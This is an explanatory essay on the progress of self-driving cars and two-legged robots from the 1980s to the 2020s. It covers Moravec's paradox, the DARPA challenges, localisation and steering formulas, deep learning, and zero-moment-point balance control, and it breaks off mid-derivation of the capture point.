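# Self-driving cars, walking robots and dynamic balance in the 2010s, and what they signalled about AI progress

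## What made seeing and walking so hard for machines?

A self-driving car steers, brakes and accelerates by computer, using its own sensors to follow the road and avoid obstacles. A walking robot faces a similar task on legs. Engineers had experimental versions of both by the 1980s, but the machines improved quickly and publicly during the 2010s, when cars drove themselves through ordinary traffic and two-legged robots recovered from shoves, ran and did backflips. Many writers took this as proof that computers were solving problems that had long seemed out of reach, and some took it as a sign that machines with human-level intelligence were near. Driverless taxis then arrived years later than many people had forecast, and other writers drew the opposite conclusion from the delay. Both conclusions depend on why these tasks were hard before 2010 and what people had claimed about the difficulty.

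Perception means turning raw sensor readings into a description of what is around the machine, for example that a grey patch is a lorry thirty metres away and getting closer. Locomotion means moving the body, on wheels or on legs. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly the whole range of mental tasks people can do. Authors disagree about whether that range includes physical skills. If it does, a robot that can walk is by definition partial progress towards AGI, but otherwise walking is at best indirect evidence of such progress.

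### A million numbers

Seeing takes people so little effort that they rarely notice how much work it involves. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who spent much of his career on the problem, explained in *Robots That Rove* (1984) that a computer receives a picture as a rectangular array of numbers, each giving the shade or colour of one point. A good picture needs about a million numbers. Nothing in the array marks where a teacup ends and the table begins, and the numbers change whenever the light does. The first programs to link a camera to a robot arm, around 1965, worked with bright cubical blocks on a dark tabletop, and even then they found and grabbed a block only some of the time.

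Shakey, a wheeled robot from the research institute SRI, dates from around 1970. Its designers cared mostly about reasoning. Their planning program, STRIPS, combined simple actions into plans, using the conditions each action required and the effects it would have. If told to push a block off a platform, it could work out that Shakey should find a ramp, push it against the platform, drive up and push the block off. Moravec still considered the planner unmatched in 1984. But Shakey's vision worked only in rooms with clean walls and a few large, smooth blocks, and it took about an hour to find a block and a ramp in a simple scene. Shakey carried out the block task only in pieces.

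Moravec himself worked on perception. His machine, the Stanford Cart, was the size of a card table and carried a television camera, and a large computer drove it by radio. *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (Moravec, 1980) describes how the program took several pictures and worked out where objects were from how far they shifted between pictures, since near things shift more than distant ones. It treated anything far enough above the ground, but not too high, as an obstacle. It then planned a path around the obstacles, rolled the Cart forward about a metre and started again. Each metre took ten to fifteen minutes, and a 20-metre indoor course with three or four swerves took about five hours.

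Outdoors, the Cart avoided two obstacles and hit a third. Moravec blamed the harsh light and the shadows. The Cart was so slow that the shadows had moved before its computer finished analysing the scene. Neptune, a simple robot that he and his colleagues later built at Carnegie Mellon, crossed a room in under an hour. Moravec estimated that an outdoor machine travelling at a few kilometres an hour would need processing about a hundred times faster than his medium-sized mainframes could supply.

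### Moravec's paradox

Meanwhile, other AI programs were doing well at things people find hard. By 1965 computers could prove theorems in logic and geometry, solve calculus problems and play a good game of checkers. Moravec generalized this contrast in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, writing that it was comparatively easy to get adult-level performance from computers on intelligence tests or at checkers, and "difficult or impossible" to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Rodney Brooks, Marvin Minsky and others made the same point in the 1980s, but it is known as Moravec's paradox.

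In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) noted that two desk-sized computers from Carnegie Mellon could play chess at the level of the world's top hundred players if they received moves by keyboard. He described the only machine robotics could offer for finding and moving the pieces as complicated and unreliable.

His explanation was evolutionary. Humans and their ancestors have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has organised large parts of the brain for both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and the brain does it clumsily. Almost everyone can see and walk, so these abilities impress nobody, while few people can play chess well. How hard a task feels to a person is therefore a poor guide to how much computing it takes.

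Moravec also estimated the size of the gap. He compared the retina, the best-understood large circuit in the human nervous system, with computer programs that detect edges and motion, and estimated that matching it would take a billion calculations a second, the full power of a Cray 2 supercomputer. Scaling this up to the brain gave ten trillion a second, or ten thousand Crays. Computers were far better than people at arithmetic. The longest unaided hand calculation of pi, which William Shanks finished in 1873 after several years, ran to 707 digits and was wrong after the 527th. In 1989 a computer calculated more than a billion digits. Moravec estimated that the average computer of 1991 was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about level at chess and theorem-proving, and a million times worse at perception and movement.

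These figures are rough, since the estimate for the whole brain is based on one circuit. The evolutionary explanation was for a gap that researchers already knew about, which is easier than predicting one, and critics have since questioned whether it predicts anything. Moravec thought the gap would close, and he expected computer hardware to match even the best-developed parts of human intelligence in less than fifty years.

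Moravec also thought that moving machines were the way to reach general intelligence. In 1984 he argued that a creature that travels keeps meeting new situations and has to respond to them. He pointed to octopus and squid, which roam and have big brains, unlike their shellfish relatives, which mostly stay put. Moravec (1990), in *The Stanford Cart and the CMU Rover*, concluded that solving perception and control step by step for a mobile machine was one of the best ways of reaching general artificial intelligence. The idea that a robot able to get around in the world is a step toward general intelligence therefore predates the videos of the 2010s by decades. At the time it rested on an analogy with animals, since no robot could yet get around well enough to test it.

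### Legs

Walking adds a time limit that the Cart didn't have. The Cart could stop for a quarter of an hour and stay where it was, but a person in mid-stride is already falling and has to put the next foot down in the right place within a fraction of a second. Roboticists use the term dynamic balance for staying upright by continuously moving and stepping, in postures where standing still would mean falling. A computer that takes ten minutes to choose each move can't keep a robot upright this way, even if it chooses well.

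Engineers could avoid the problem by using wheels, and Moravec expected the first general-purpose robots to do so, partly because legged robots used too much power. The best-known walking robot before 2010 was ASIMO, a humanoid that Honda unveiled in 2000 and demonstrated to visitors in Tokyo. It moved slowly, on flat floors prepared for it.

### An autobahn and a desert

A fast-moving car cannot stop to calculate either, yet self-driving cars made progress surprisingly early. In 1987 a test vehicle from the German military's Bundeswehr University Munich drove itself by camera along more than 20 kilometres of empty autobahn at up to 96 km/h. Software controlled the steering and speed, and only engine power limited its top speed. *The development of machine vision for road vehicles in the last decade* (Dickmanns, 2002), written by the engineer who led the work, describes the drive. Seven years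 after Moravec's thesis, the vehicle's top speed was about 24,000 times the Cart's average.

Better processors explain part of this. The rest of the explanation is that a motorway is far easier to see than a cluttered room. Lane markings are continuous and bend gradually, and cars move predictably, while an indoor obstacle course has no such regularities. Ernst Dickmanns built the regularities of the motorway into his software as mathematical models. The program predicted where the lane edges would appear in the next image, searched only those regions, and used what it found to correct the prediction, so it never had to interpret the whole image.

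By October 1994, two Mercedes saloons with the same kind of vision were driving near Paris in normal three-lane traffic at up to 130 km/h, and they covered thousands of kilometres. One of them carried about 60 small processors, and its software updated its picture of the road roughly every 80 milliseconds. A car at 130 km/h travels about three metres in that time.

Computers could not yet recognise traffic signs, pedestrians or cyclists in real time. They recognised even other vehicles too unreliably in varied light and weather for a product, so carmakers chose radar for their first distance-keeping cruise controls. Dickmanns reported an estimate that handling more complex scenes robustly would take a hundred to a thousand times more computing power, which nobody could expect before about 2010. He had no doubt that computer vision would eventually be able, in principle, to solve every problem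 that human vision can.

Driverless vehicles did much worse away from marked roads. In 2004 DARPA, the research agency of the US military, held its first Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles over a route of about 150 miles through the Mojave Desert. The best entrant failed to complete eight miles and took hours to get that far, according to the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, whose book *Race Against the Machine* (2011) is excerpted in WBUR's *Can We Win The 'Race Against The Machine'?*. Dickmanns's vehicle had gone farther 17 years earlier, but the desert was harder because its tracks had no lane markings or steady curves for the software to predict. The desert was still easier than driving across town in one respect, since it had no oncoming traffic.

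### The left turn against traffic

The most quoted statement of the difficulty appeared that same year, from two economists, Frank Levy of MIT and Richard Murnane of Harvard, who wanted to know which kinds of work computers would take over. In *The New Division of Labor*, Levy and Murnane (2004) pointed out that computers had played good chess since the 1960s, but nobody had yet managed to program a machine to cross a crowded room and pick an apple from a bowl, which a four-year-old can do. The success in chess had made it easy to assume that such simple tasks would follow.

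Levy and Murnane explain their reasoning most clearly in *How Computerized Work and Globalization Shape Human Skill Demands* (2005), a paper they adapted from their book. Computers execute rules, so a computer can take over a task if someone can put the information into a form it can use and express the processing as rules. Some rules are deductive, such as checking whether a credit card number matches one in the reservation database. Others are inductive, meaning equations whose parameters come from past cases, such as a formula for mortgage defaults based on old loans. Levy and Murnane explicitly counted neural networks among the inductive rules.

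They thought a truck driver's left turn across oncoming traffic failed both conditions. The driver takes in the street, the pavement and the feel of the brake pedal and steering wheel, which are hard to represent for a computer. The driver also cannot explain how this information becomes a decision. They quoted the philosopher Michael Polanyi, "We can know more than we can tell", and compared the problem to explaining to a child how to ride a bicycle.

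Later writers stated Levy and Murnane's claim more strongly than they did. In the book passage that WBUR reprints, Levy and Murnane find it "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that would reproduce the driver's behaviour. They write that putting such knowledge into software is "at present enormously difficult" for "all but highly structured situations", an exception that could include an empty autobahn. They conclude that computers "cannot easily substitute" for people in such jobs. The 2005 paper uses the qualifiers "unlikely" and "at least today". The book's opening chapter adds that the boundary between human and computer work moves as computer scientists extend what computers can do.

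None of this amounts to calling automated driving impossible. Yet Brynjolfsson and McAfee summarised the book as asserting that driving in traffic is "not automatable", and Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford, in *The Future of Employment*, summarised it as claiming that driving is "insusceptible to automation". Some people did hold this stronger view. The newspaper columnist John Naughton admitted in *Reflections on the revolution in automobiles* that ten years earlier he would confidently have said that computers could not drive in a crowded city.

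People have confused three claims about machine driving, and a working driverless car is different evidence for each. The strongest is that no machine could drive in traffic, even in principle. Neither Levy and Murnane nor Moravec held this view, and Dickmanns rejected it. One car that drove competently through a city would refute it.

Polanyi's phrase does support the narrower claim that no programmer could write down the rules of driving, because drivers cannot state them. A driverless car would refute this claim only if it drove by hand-written rules, not if its software learned from recorded examples. Autor (2014) observed in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* that machines that infer unstated rules from human examples were by then the main hope of getting round the problem.

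The most modest claim is that the task was beyond the computers and methods of the day. Later success can make this claim out of date but cannot refute it.

Levy and Murnane made a modest claim about what machines could do "at present", though they were pessimistic about how soon that would change. The claim covered machine learning as well as hand-written programs, because their definition of a rule included trained neural networks, and they doubted that rules of that kind could handle the left turn either. The phrase "at present" protects the claim from outright refutation, but they left open how long the limit would last.

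## How did cars come to drive themselves?

No vehicle finished DARPA's first desert race in 2004. Five finished the second in October 2005, and in 2007 six completed a course among moving traffic on the streets of a former air force base. In October 2010 Google announced that its self-driving cars had driven 140,000 miles on public roads in California. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team that won in 2005, and Chris Urmson, who played a key part in the Carnegie Mellon team that won in 2007, both went on to build cars for Google.

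Their software shared a common design. In *Toward Robotic Cars*, Thrun (2010) divided it into perception, planning (making driving decisions) and control (moving the steering wheel, throttle and brake).

### A left turn, step by step

A driverless car of about 2010 is waiting to turn left at a junction as another car approaches from the opposite direction. Levy and Murnane had used the left turn as an example of a task that computers could not easily take over.

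The waiting car's main sensor is a lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. The unit on the roof of the Stanford and Google cars had 64 laser beams and spun ten times a second. It produced about a million points a second, recording each point's position in three dimensions and how brightly the surface reflected infrared light (Levinson and Thrun, 2010, *Robust Vehicle Localization in Urban Environments Using Probabilistic Maps*). Radar gives a coarser picture but measures an object's speed directly, from the change in frequency of the returning wave. It also works in rain and snow that can blind a lidar (*Self-driving cars find their way in the world*, Physics Today). The car uses a camera to detect the traffic light.

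Moravec's Cart had to work out an obstacle's distance by comparing photographs. Lidar measures distance directly, which removes a large part of the problem that had occupied him. In *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (2008), Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues explained that they relied mostly on lasers and radar because direct measurements of distance and speed mattered more for their race than the richer data from cameras, which were harder to interpret. They avoided the general problem of machine vision, which was still unsolved when they won.

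### Where is the car?

Before the car can turn, its software must work out which lane the car is in. A traffic lane is only a few metres wide, and Urmson told a robotics conference in 2011 that a position from GPS alone could be off by several metres (Gianchandani, 2011, *How Google's Self-Driving Car Works*). So the software compares what the lidar detects with a stored map and looks for the position where the two line up, a process engineers call localisation.

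Neither GPS nor the map match is exact, and the software has to combine them. Suppose its running estimate, from GPS and the rotation of the wheels, puts the car 100 metres along the street with a variance of 4. Variance is the average of the squared error, so a variance of 4 means a typical error of 2 metres. The map match puts the car at 102 metres with a variance of 1, a typical error of 1 metre. The best way to combine them is to weight each position by one divided by its variance, which gives the running estimate a weight of 0.25 and the map match a weight of 1:

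Position = (0.25 × 100 + 1 × 102) ÷ (0.25 + 1) = 127 ÷ 1.25 = 101.6 metres

Variance = 1 ÷ (0.25 + 1) = 0.8

The typical error is now about 0.9 metres, smaller than that of either source. A poor measurement can improve a better one because their errors are independent, so they sometimes point in opposite directions and partly cancel. If the map match gets a share *w* of the total weight, the variance of the mixture is *w*² × 1 + (1 − *w*)² × 4. Using the map match alone (*w* = 1) gives 1, and using the running estimate alone (*w* = 0) gives 4. A plain average (*w* = 0.5) gives 1.25, which is worse than using the map match alone. The variance is lowest, at 0.8, when *w* = 0.8, which is the share the formula assigns.

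Then the car moves and the calculation starts again. If it rolls forward 10 metres, and the wheel sensors add a variance of 0.2, the new estimate is 111.6 metres with a variance of 1, which the next map match will correct. This cycle of predicting and correcting is a Kalman filter, and Dickmanns's vehicle had already used the same idea to follow lane edges on the autobahn. Stanley, the Stanford car that won in 2005, ran a version of the filter 100 times a second on 15 quantities, including its position, speed and tilt. In a test on a paved road, its position was off by only 1.7 metres after 1.3 kilometres without GPS.

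If a street has changed since it was mapped, matching a new scan to the map can give a wrong position with a small variance, and the software will then give that position most of the weight. To guard against this, Levinson and Thrun divided the road surface into squares 15 centimetres across and stored each square's average infrared brightness and how much that brightness had varied. Squares that passing cars had crossed during mapping varied a lot, so they counted for little when the software looked for a match. Levinson and Thrun also set a minimum variance, because a road that has changed since mapping can look consistent within the map and within the new scan but differ between them. Their system located the car to within about 10 centimetres, and the car drove itself for hundreds of miles in dense traffic on narrow city streets that earlier methods could not handle.

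### The other car, and the decision to go

The next job is to find the approaching car. Junior, the Stanford car that came second in 2007, compared successive laser scans. If a patch of space was empty in one scan and occupied in the next, something had probably moved into it. Boss, the Carnegie Mellon car that won, had a separate program for each type of sensor. These programs detected possible vehicles, and a central program matched them with vehicles it was already tracking. It modelled each vehicle as a box or a point, whichever fitted the data better, and deleted any that no sensor had picked up for a while.

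Tracking gives another vehicle's current position and speed, but the decision to turn depends on where that vehicle will be over the next few seconds. Boss's programmers assumed that a vehicle on a road would stay in its lane. Where a driver had a choice, such as at a junction, the software generated one prediction for each option. In parking lots, which have no lanes, it extrapolated from the vehicle's current motion.

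In a simplified version of the calculation, the approaching car is 60 metres away and travelling at 12 metres a second, so it will reach the junction in five seconds. If the turn takes four seconds and the programmers insist on a margin of two, the waiting car stays where it is. Levy and Murnane had doubted that anyone could write down the rules a driver uses to judge such a gap. The engineers didn't try to, and instead replaced the driver's judgment with measurements that no driver can make.

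Once the gap is long enough, the software plans a path. Boss planned in three layers. The first chose the route, the second decided when to change lanes or whose turn it was at a junction, and the third worked out the car's exact movement. When Boss was following a lane, the third layer generated several possible paths ending at slightly different distances from the centre of the lane. It scored each path for closeness to obstacles, distance from the centre line, smoothness and other criteria, and the car followed the best one.

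The last step is to steer along the path. Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues (2006), in *Stanley*, gave the basic rule in one line:

steering angle = ψ + arctan(*k* × *x* ÷ *u*)

Here ψ is the angle between the car's direction and the path's, *x* is the sideways distance from the front wheels to the path, *u* is the speed and *k* is a constant that the engineers chose. A car parallel to its path but one metre to the side, travelling at 10 metres a second with *k* = 1, turns its wheels by almost 6 degrees, the arctangent of 0.1. At 20 metres a second it turns them by about 3 degrees, because the same angle moves a faster car sideways more quickly. Thrun and colleagues proved that for small errors the sideways distance shrinks exponentially. With *k* = 1, about 37 per cent of it remains after one second and 5 per cent after three. They then added corrections for steering delays and slipping tyres.

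The car goes through all of this continuously. Stanley and Junior took about 300 milliseconds to react to new sensor data.

### Stanley in the desert

The 2005 race tested only part of this sequence. Stanley had to find the drivable part of a permitted corridor and avoid obstacles, at speed, for 132 miles. It never had to choose a route, because two hours before the start DARPA gave each team a file of 2,935 coordinates marking the route, with the corridor's width and a speed limit for each stretch. It also never had to deal with a moving vehicle, since officials paused the slower robot whenever a faster one caught up.

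Five lasers on the car's roof scanned the ground ahead. The software divided the ground into a grid and marked a square as an obstacle if two nearby laser points differed in height by more than a set amount, for example 15 centimetres. The lasers reached up to 30 metres ahead, and at that distance an error of half a degree in the car's estimated tilt shifts a point's measured height by 26 centimetres. The software could therefore mistake flat road for an obstacle. On the team's test data it marked 12.6 per cent of the drivable ground as obstacles, enough to force the car off the road.

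The team noticed that these phantom heights grew with the time between the two laser readings, because the error in the tilt estimate drifts. They changed the software to treat a height difference as less certain the further apart in time the readings were, and to mark an obstacle only when the probability that the step was real passed a threshold. To set the test's thresholds, a person drove the car over clear ground. The team labelled the strip the car had covered as drivable and the strips on either side as obstacles, and a learning program adjusted the thresholds to fit these labels. On separate data, the share of drivable ground marked as obstacles fell from 12.6 per cent to 0.002 per cent.

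The lasers could detect obstacles out to about 22 metres, which was enough for 25 miles an hour. Thrun's team calculated that winning would take 35 miles an hour, at which a car covers 22 metres in 1.4 seconds, so they used a camera to see further. The software learned the colours of the ground just ahead that the lasers had found drivable, and looked for the same colours further up the road, out to about 70 metres. It relearned them continuously, so it adapted within a second when the car passed from tarmac to grass. The team did not trust the camera to steer, but if it found no clear corridor within 40 metres, the car slowed to 25 miles an hour and relied on its lasers. Stanley finished in 6 hours 53 minutes and 58 seconds. The team estimated that without the camera it would have taken about 7 hours 5 minutes, possibly finishing behind one of the Carnegie Mellon entries.

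Testing probably contributed as much as any algorithm. The team measured the average distance between failures that forced the safety driver in the car to take over. It rose from about one mile in December 2004 to 20 miles in July 2005. Stanley then drove its last 418 miles before the qualifying event without a failure. Even so, the laser data stalled 17 times during the race, and the car swerved sharply around obstacles that were not there, once driving up onto the roadside bank.

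Thrun and colleagues were frank about the limits. Stanley could not drive in traffic, and its software could not tell tall grass from rocks.

### Boss in the mock city

The 2007 race, the Urban Challenge, added traffic. Eleven driverless vehicles qualified for the final, where they shared the roads with about 50 cars driven by people and had to obey California's traffic rules. Six finished the 85-kilometre course, three of them without human intervention. Boss won in 4 hours 10 minutes, averaging 22.5 kilometres an hour and finishing about 19 minutes ahead of Junior.

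One qualifying test required the vehicles to merge into dense moving traffic and turn across it. This was very close to Levy and Murnane's left turn, and Boss did it three years after their book came out. But the course had no pedestrians or traffic lights, and the team had prepared for it in detail, so the test arguably falls within the "highly structured situations" that Levy and Murnane excluded.

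Much of that preparation went into the map. Team members traced the paved roads by hand from aerial photographs, instead of having Boss work out their shape as it drove. The car located itself by matching painted lane markings to the tracing. In one test the team covered the GPS antennas with aluminium caps, and Boss stayed in its lane for more than 5.7 kilometres although its uncorrected position drifted by up to 2.5 metres. In the final, lane matching corrected the car's position by more than half a metre for over 16 minutes. Urmson and colleagues concluded that without this correction the car would probably have spent significant time off the road or in the wrong lane.

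Errors in the map could also cause trouble. Before one qualifying run, the team drew the inner lanes of a corner incorrectly. Boss could still steer, but its software used those lanes to predict the paths of other cars, and it predicted that they were about to enter Boss's lane. Boss stopped for about 20 seconds, then crossed the centre line for a while before returning to its lane.

Programmers wrote most of Boss's driving behaviour by hand. They defined a vehicle as anything that had recently moved and was in a lane or a parking lot. The software had no other way to tell a stopped car from a barrel, so Boss would wait equally long behind either. The programmers also wrote a series of procedures for getting the car unstuck, named shimmy, jimmy, shake, bake and wiggle. The last one ran if the car had moved less than a metre in five minutes, and gave it a random nearby point to drive to. The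 team tested the car in more than 250 driving situations, from stopping at a stop sign to getting through a jammed junction.

Boss therefore bears on Polanyi's point that people know more than they can tell, because programmers did write down enough rules for a car to drive in traffic, at least in a simplified city. Urmson and colleagues did not think the method would extend to ordinary streets without much more work. They wrote that human-level driving would need a far richer description of the surroundings, and that drivers communicate through gestures, eye contact and small changes of speed that Boss could not interpret. They also knew of no way to prove that such a system was safe. Even a long list of test situations could lead engineers to build a car that passes the tests and fails elsewhere.

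### Google's cars

Google put the same approach on public roads. According to its announcement, quoted in John Naughton's blog post *What Google's driving at*, the cars had driven from its Mountain View campus to Santa Monica, down Lombard Street in San Francisco, over the Golden Gate Bridge and around Lake Tahoe, with trained operators on board. They had covered more than 140,000 miles with occasional human intervention and 1,000 miles with none. CBS News' *Robot Cars Invade Calif., on Orders From Google* reported seven test cars, and Carnegie Mellon (2010) reported eight.

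The reports gave the mileage but not the number of takeovers, so nobody outside the company could calculate the distance between failures, as the Stanford team had done for Stanley. IEEE Spectrum's *Google's Autonomous Car Takes To The Streets* described two takeovers during a demonstration for the New York Times, one when a cyclist ran a red light and the other when a car in front stopped and began to back into a parking space. Both are ordinary city events in which someone does something other than continue along their lane.

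The cars carried the 64-beam lidar, four radars and a camera for traffic lights, but Urmson gave the maps nearly as much weight in his account of how they worked. Before a car drove itself along a road, Google's engineers drove the route one or more times to record it. The car used the recording to locate itself precisely. The recording also simplified perception, because anything in both the recording and the live scan, such as a pole or a mailbox, was probably part of the street, while anything only in the live scan might be a pedestrian. This method required someone to map every road first and keep the maps current. By October 2011 the fleet had covered more than 190,000 miles, but the project was still far from a commercial product.

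In *Toward Robotic Cars*, published the same year as Google's announcement, Thrun listed conditions the races had not tested, including new roads, moved lanes and construction zones. He thought the main elements of autonomous driving were in place, but wrote that sensors, computers and software would have to become orders of magnitude more reliable to match human drivers.

### What deep learning changed

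In the late 1980s, Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon had already trained a small neural network on examples to steer a van from camera images, and Thrun and colleagues compared their use of human driving to his work. In Stanley, learning mostly adjusted numbers inside a design that people had written, but after 2012 it began to replace such designs.

That year Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network in the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Given five guesses per photograph, the Toronto network missed the right answer 15.3 per cent of the time, against 26.2 per cent for the next best entry. Earlier programs had looked for visual features that researchers designed, such as patterns of edges. The Toronto network had many layers, hence the term deep learning, and it learned its own features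 from about 1.2 million labelled photographs.

In the same year, driving researchers gained a test that let them measure what this meant for their work. Andreas Geiger, Philip Lenz and Raquel Urtasun published KITTI, a set of recordings from a car with cameras and a lidar, driven in and around the German city of Karlsruhe. They found that programs that ranked high on existing laboratory tests often did worse than average on real streets. One task was to draw a box around each car in an image. A box counted only if it overlapped the true one by at least 70 per cent, and the score, average precision, was higher for programs that found more of the cars and raised fewer false alarms.

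On KITTI's middle level of difficulty, an early detector with hand-designed features scored about 56 per cent. Faster R-CNN, a general-purpose neural network detector, scored about 82 per cent in 2015, and the best entries reached about 90 per cent by 2017. This meant that a camera could now do work that the teams of 2007 had left to lasers. But KITTI scores are a poor direct measure of safety. The recordings came from daytime driving around one city. A driving system also gets many chances to detect a car as it approaches, so missing it in one image may not matter, but missing an unfamiliar object in every image can be fatal.

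Neural networks took over prediction next. Boss's programmers had assumed that cars stay in their lanes. A learned predictor instead uses the map and the recent movements of everything nearby to produce several possible futures, with a probability for each. Nobody has to label the training data, because a recording of traffic already shows what each car did next. In the left-turn example, a network can learn from such recordings that an oncoming car which slows and drifts towards the kerb is probably about to turn off, without a programmer writing that rule.

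The most radical step was to drop the separate stages. In 2016 a team at the chipmaker Nvidia trained one network to turn camera images directly into steering commands, using about 72 hours of human driving. On a drive in New Jersey the network steered about 98 per cent of the time, with each human intervention counted as six seconds of human steering. It also steered for 10 miles on a multi-lane highway without intervention. A person still had to choose routes and decide when to change lanes, which Boss's upper layers had done.

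A network trained to copy good human drivers sees few examples of how to get back into lane, because good drivers rarely drift out of it. A small mistake therefore puts the network in a situation it has not learned, where it makes larger ones. Nvidia's team added images from cameras mounted to the left and right, which showed the road as it would look from an off-centre car, and paired them with the steering that would correct the error. In 2018 researchers at Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, reported that plain imitation was not enough for complex situations, even with 30 million training examples. They got better results by adding artificial examples in which the car had strayed or was about to crash, and by penalising bad outcomes directly.

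### The systems of 2025 and 2026

Tesla's driver-assistance software uses cameras without lidar. In the version that reached customers in early 2024, the company replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city driving with a single neural network trained on millions of video clips.

Waymo still uses detailed maps and the same three kinds of sensor as Google's early cars. Waymo's *A suite of sensors means safer rides, safer roads* gives the range of its lidar as up to 300 metres, while MIT Technology Review put the range on the early Google cars at roughly 70 metres. The hardware Waymo announced in 2024 has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars. The software has changed more than the sensors. In late 2025 Waymo described one large model at the centre of its system. Part of it fuses the sensor data quickly enough for immediate reactions, and another part, built on Google's Gemini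 models, interprets unusual scenes. A further network uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and to propose paths for the car. Separate software checks the path before the car follows it.

The older stages are still recognisable in Waymo's system, although learned networks now do most of the processing within them. Both companies now rely mostly on learning from examples, which Autor described in 2014 as the way around Polanyi's problem. This makes faults harder to trace. When Boss stopped at the corner in 2007, its engineers replayed the data and found the lane they had drawn incorrectly. A mistake in a large network seldom has a single location like that, so engineers usually have to find or create more examples of the situation, retrain the network and test whether the fix has made it worse at something else.

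## How does a two-legged robot keep its balance?

A two-legged robot in mid-stride has to put its next foot down in the right place to avoid falling, whereas a self-driving car whose software fails can usually brake and stand still. Engineers can guide the robot's steps with model-based control, in which a program calculates its movements from equations of its physics, or with learned control, in which a neural network learns to balance by trial and error, usually in simulation. The robots that ran and did backflips in the 2010s relied almost entirely on model-based control, while most new humanoids since 2023 have used learned control to walk.

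### The flat-footed walk

The safest way for a robot to walk is to keep its centre of mass, the average position of all its weight, above its support polygon, the area on the ground that its feet cover or enclose, so that it never begins to fall. When the robot stands on one foot, that area is the sole. In 1977 Robert McGhee's group at Ohio State University built a six-legged machine that walked this way at a few yards a minute. The roboticist Marc Raibert called such machines static crawlers in *Legged Robots* (1986). They have to be slow because the rule doesn't account for momentum, which tips a fast machine over if it stops suddenly with its weight too near its front feet.

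To walk at a human pace, a robot needs a balance rule that accounts for acceleration. Miomir Vukobratović, an engineer in Belgrade, published the idea behind the most widely used rule in the late 1960s. Vukobratović and Borovac (2004), in *Zero-Moment Point*, point out that a walking robot has a motor at every joint, but no motor connects its foot to the ground. The ground can push the foot up but cannot hold it down. A program therefore has to keep the foot flat by controlling how the rest of the body moves.

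The ground pushes on every part of the sole, but one force at a single point would have the same effect. That point is called the zero moment point because the ground's push has no tendency to tip the foot around it. If the robot brakes, the point moves towards its toes. The foot stays flat as long as the point stays inside the sole. If a movement would need the point to lie beyond the toes, where there is no sole for the ground to push on, the push stays at the edge and the robot rotates over its toes.

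Engineers used this to plan a walk that kept the zero moment point well inside the sole, which the robot then carried out with small corrections. A robot from Ichiro Kato's laboratory at Waseda University first walked this way in 1984. Honda started its own research in 1986 and unveiled a humanoid called P2 in 1996, four years before ASIMO.

Honda compares the three ways its P2 robot corrected its balance to what a person does when about to fall. If the robot tilted forward a little, it pressed down with its toes, which moved the ground's push forward and tipped it back. This stopped working once the push reached the edge of the sole. If the tilt grew, the robot accelerated its upper body in the direction of the fall, which tipped it backwards, just as a train does to standing passengers when it speeds up. The body was then ahead of its planned position, so the robot took a longer step to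 catch up.

The method produced a cautious walk. Robots like ASIMO kept their soles flat and their knees bent. A person rolls from heel to toe and spends part of every step on the edge of a foot, which the rule forbids.

### An upside-down pendulum

A humanoid has dozens of joints, and its full equations of motion are long. Engineers found that a simpler model worked surprisingly well. It treats the robot as an upside-down pendulum, with a single weight that stays at a constant height on top of a weightless leg.

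Let *x* be the horizontal position of the centre of mass, *p* the position of the point of support, *z* the height and *m* the mass. The leg pushes on the weight along the line from *p* to the centre of mass. The upward part of that push has to equal the weight, *m* × *g*, where *g* is the acceleration of gravity, or the body would rise or sink. Because the push points along the leg, its sideways part is to its upward part as *x* − *p* is to *z*. The sideways part is therefore *m* × *g* × (*x* − *p*) ÷ *z*. Dividing by the mass gives

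acceleration = (*g* ÷ *z*) × (*x* − *p*)

Mass does not affect the acceleration, so a heavy robot falls just as fast as a light one of the same height. If a robot's centre of mass is 1 metre high and 10 centimetres past the point of support, it accelerates at about 1 metre per second squared. This increases the lean, which increases the acceleration further. If the same robot starts at rest with a lean of 1 centimetre, it will be leaning more than 11 centimetres one second later.

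For a robot with real feet, *p* is the zero moment point. Rearranging the formula shows how the body's movement shifts it:

*p* = *x* − (*z* ÷ *g*) × acceleration

Suppose the robot's toes reach 12 centimetres in front of its ankle and its centre of mass is 15 centimetres in front. If it stood still, its zero moment point would have to be at 15 centimetres, beyond the toes, so the robot would tip over. If its body accelerates forward at 1 metre per second squared, the point moves back to about 5 centimetres and the foot stays flat. The robot can't keep accelerating forever, so it soon has to put its other foot down.

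*Biped Walking Pattern Generation by using Preview Control of Zero-Moment Point* (Kajita, Kanehiro and colleagues, 2003) models a walking robot as a cart running on top of a table whose single foot is too small. The table topples if the cart stops near the edge, but it stays up for a while if the cart accelerates outwards at the right rate.

Kajita and colleagues used the formula in reverse. The planned footsteps fix where the zero moment point should be at each instant, and the program has to find a body movement that puts it there. The point jumps from the back foot to the front foot at each step, but a heavy body can only move smoothly, so the body has to start moving before the jump. They compared this to steering on a winding road by watching the road ahead. Their program followed the desired point accurately when it looked 1.6 seconds ahead. When it looked only 0.8 seconds ahead, it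 overshot and undershot the point, although the walk remained stable.

The pendulum model leaves out swinging legs and arms and any rotation of the trunk. When Kajita and colleagues checked it against a detailed model of a real humanoid, 154 centimetres tall and weighing 58 kilograms, the zero moment point was wrong by up to 2.3 centimetres in the walking direction, which matters on a short foot. They calculated the error in advance and corrected the plan, cutting the maximum error to 1.2 centimetres. The robot then climbed a spiral staircase in simulation.

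### Where to put the foot

Planning around fixed footsteps suits stairs and stepping stones, where the feet have to land in particular places, but after a shove a robot has to change where it steps. In 2006 Jerry Pratt and colleagues worked out where a robot must step to come to rest, and called that spot the capture point.

It follows from the pendulum formula. As the body moves up to and over its foot, it slows down, and throughout a step the quantity *v*² − (*g* ÷ *z*) × (*x* − *p*)² keeps the same value, where *v* is the body's speed. To stop exactly above the foot, the robot needs *v* and *x* − *p* to reach zero together. The quantity would then be zero, and since it never changes during the step, it must be zero from the moment the foot lands. Solving for the foot's position gives

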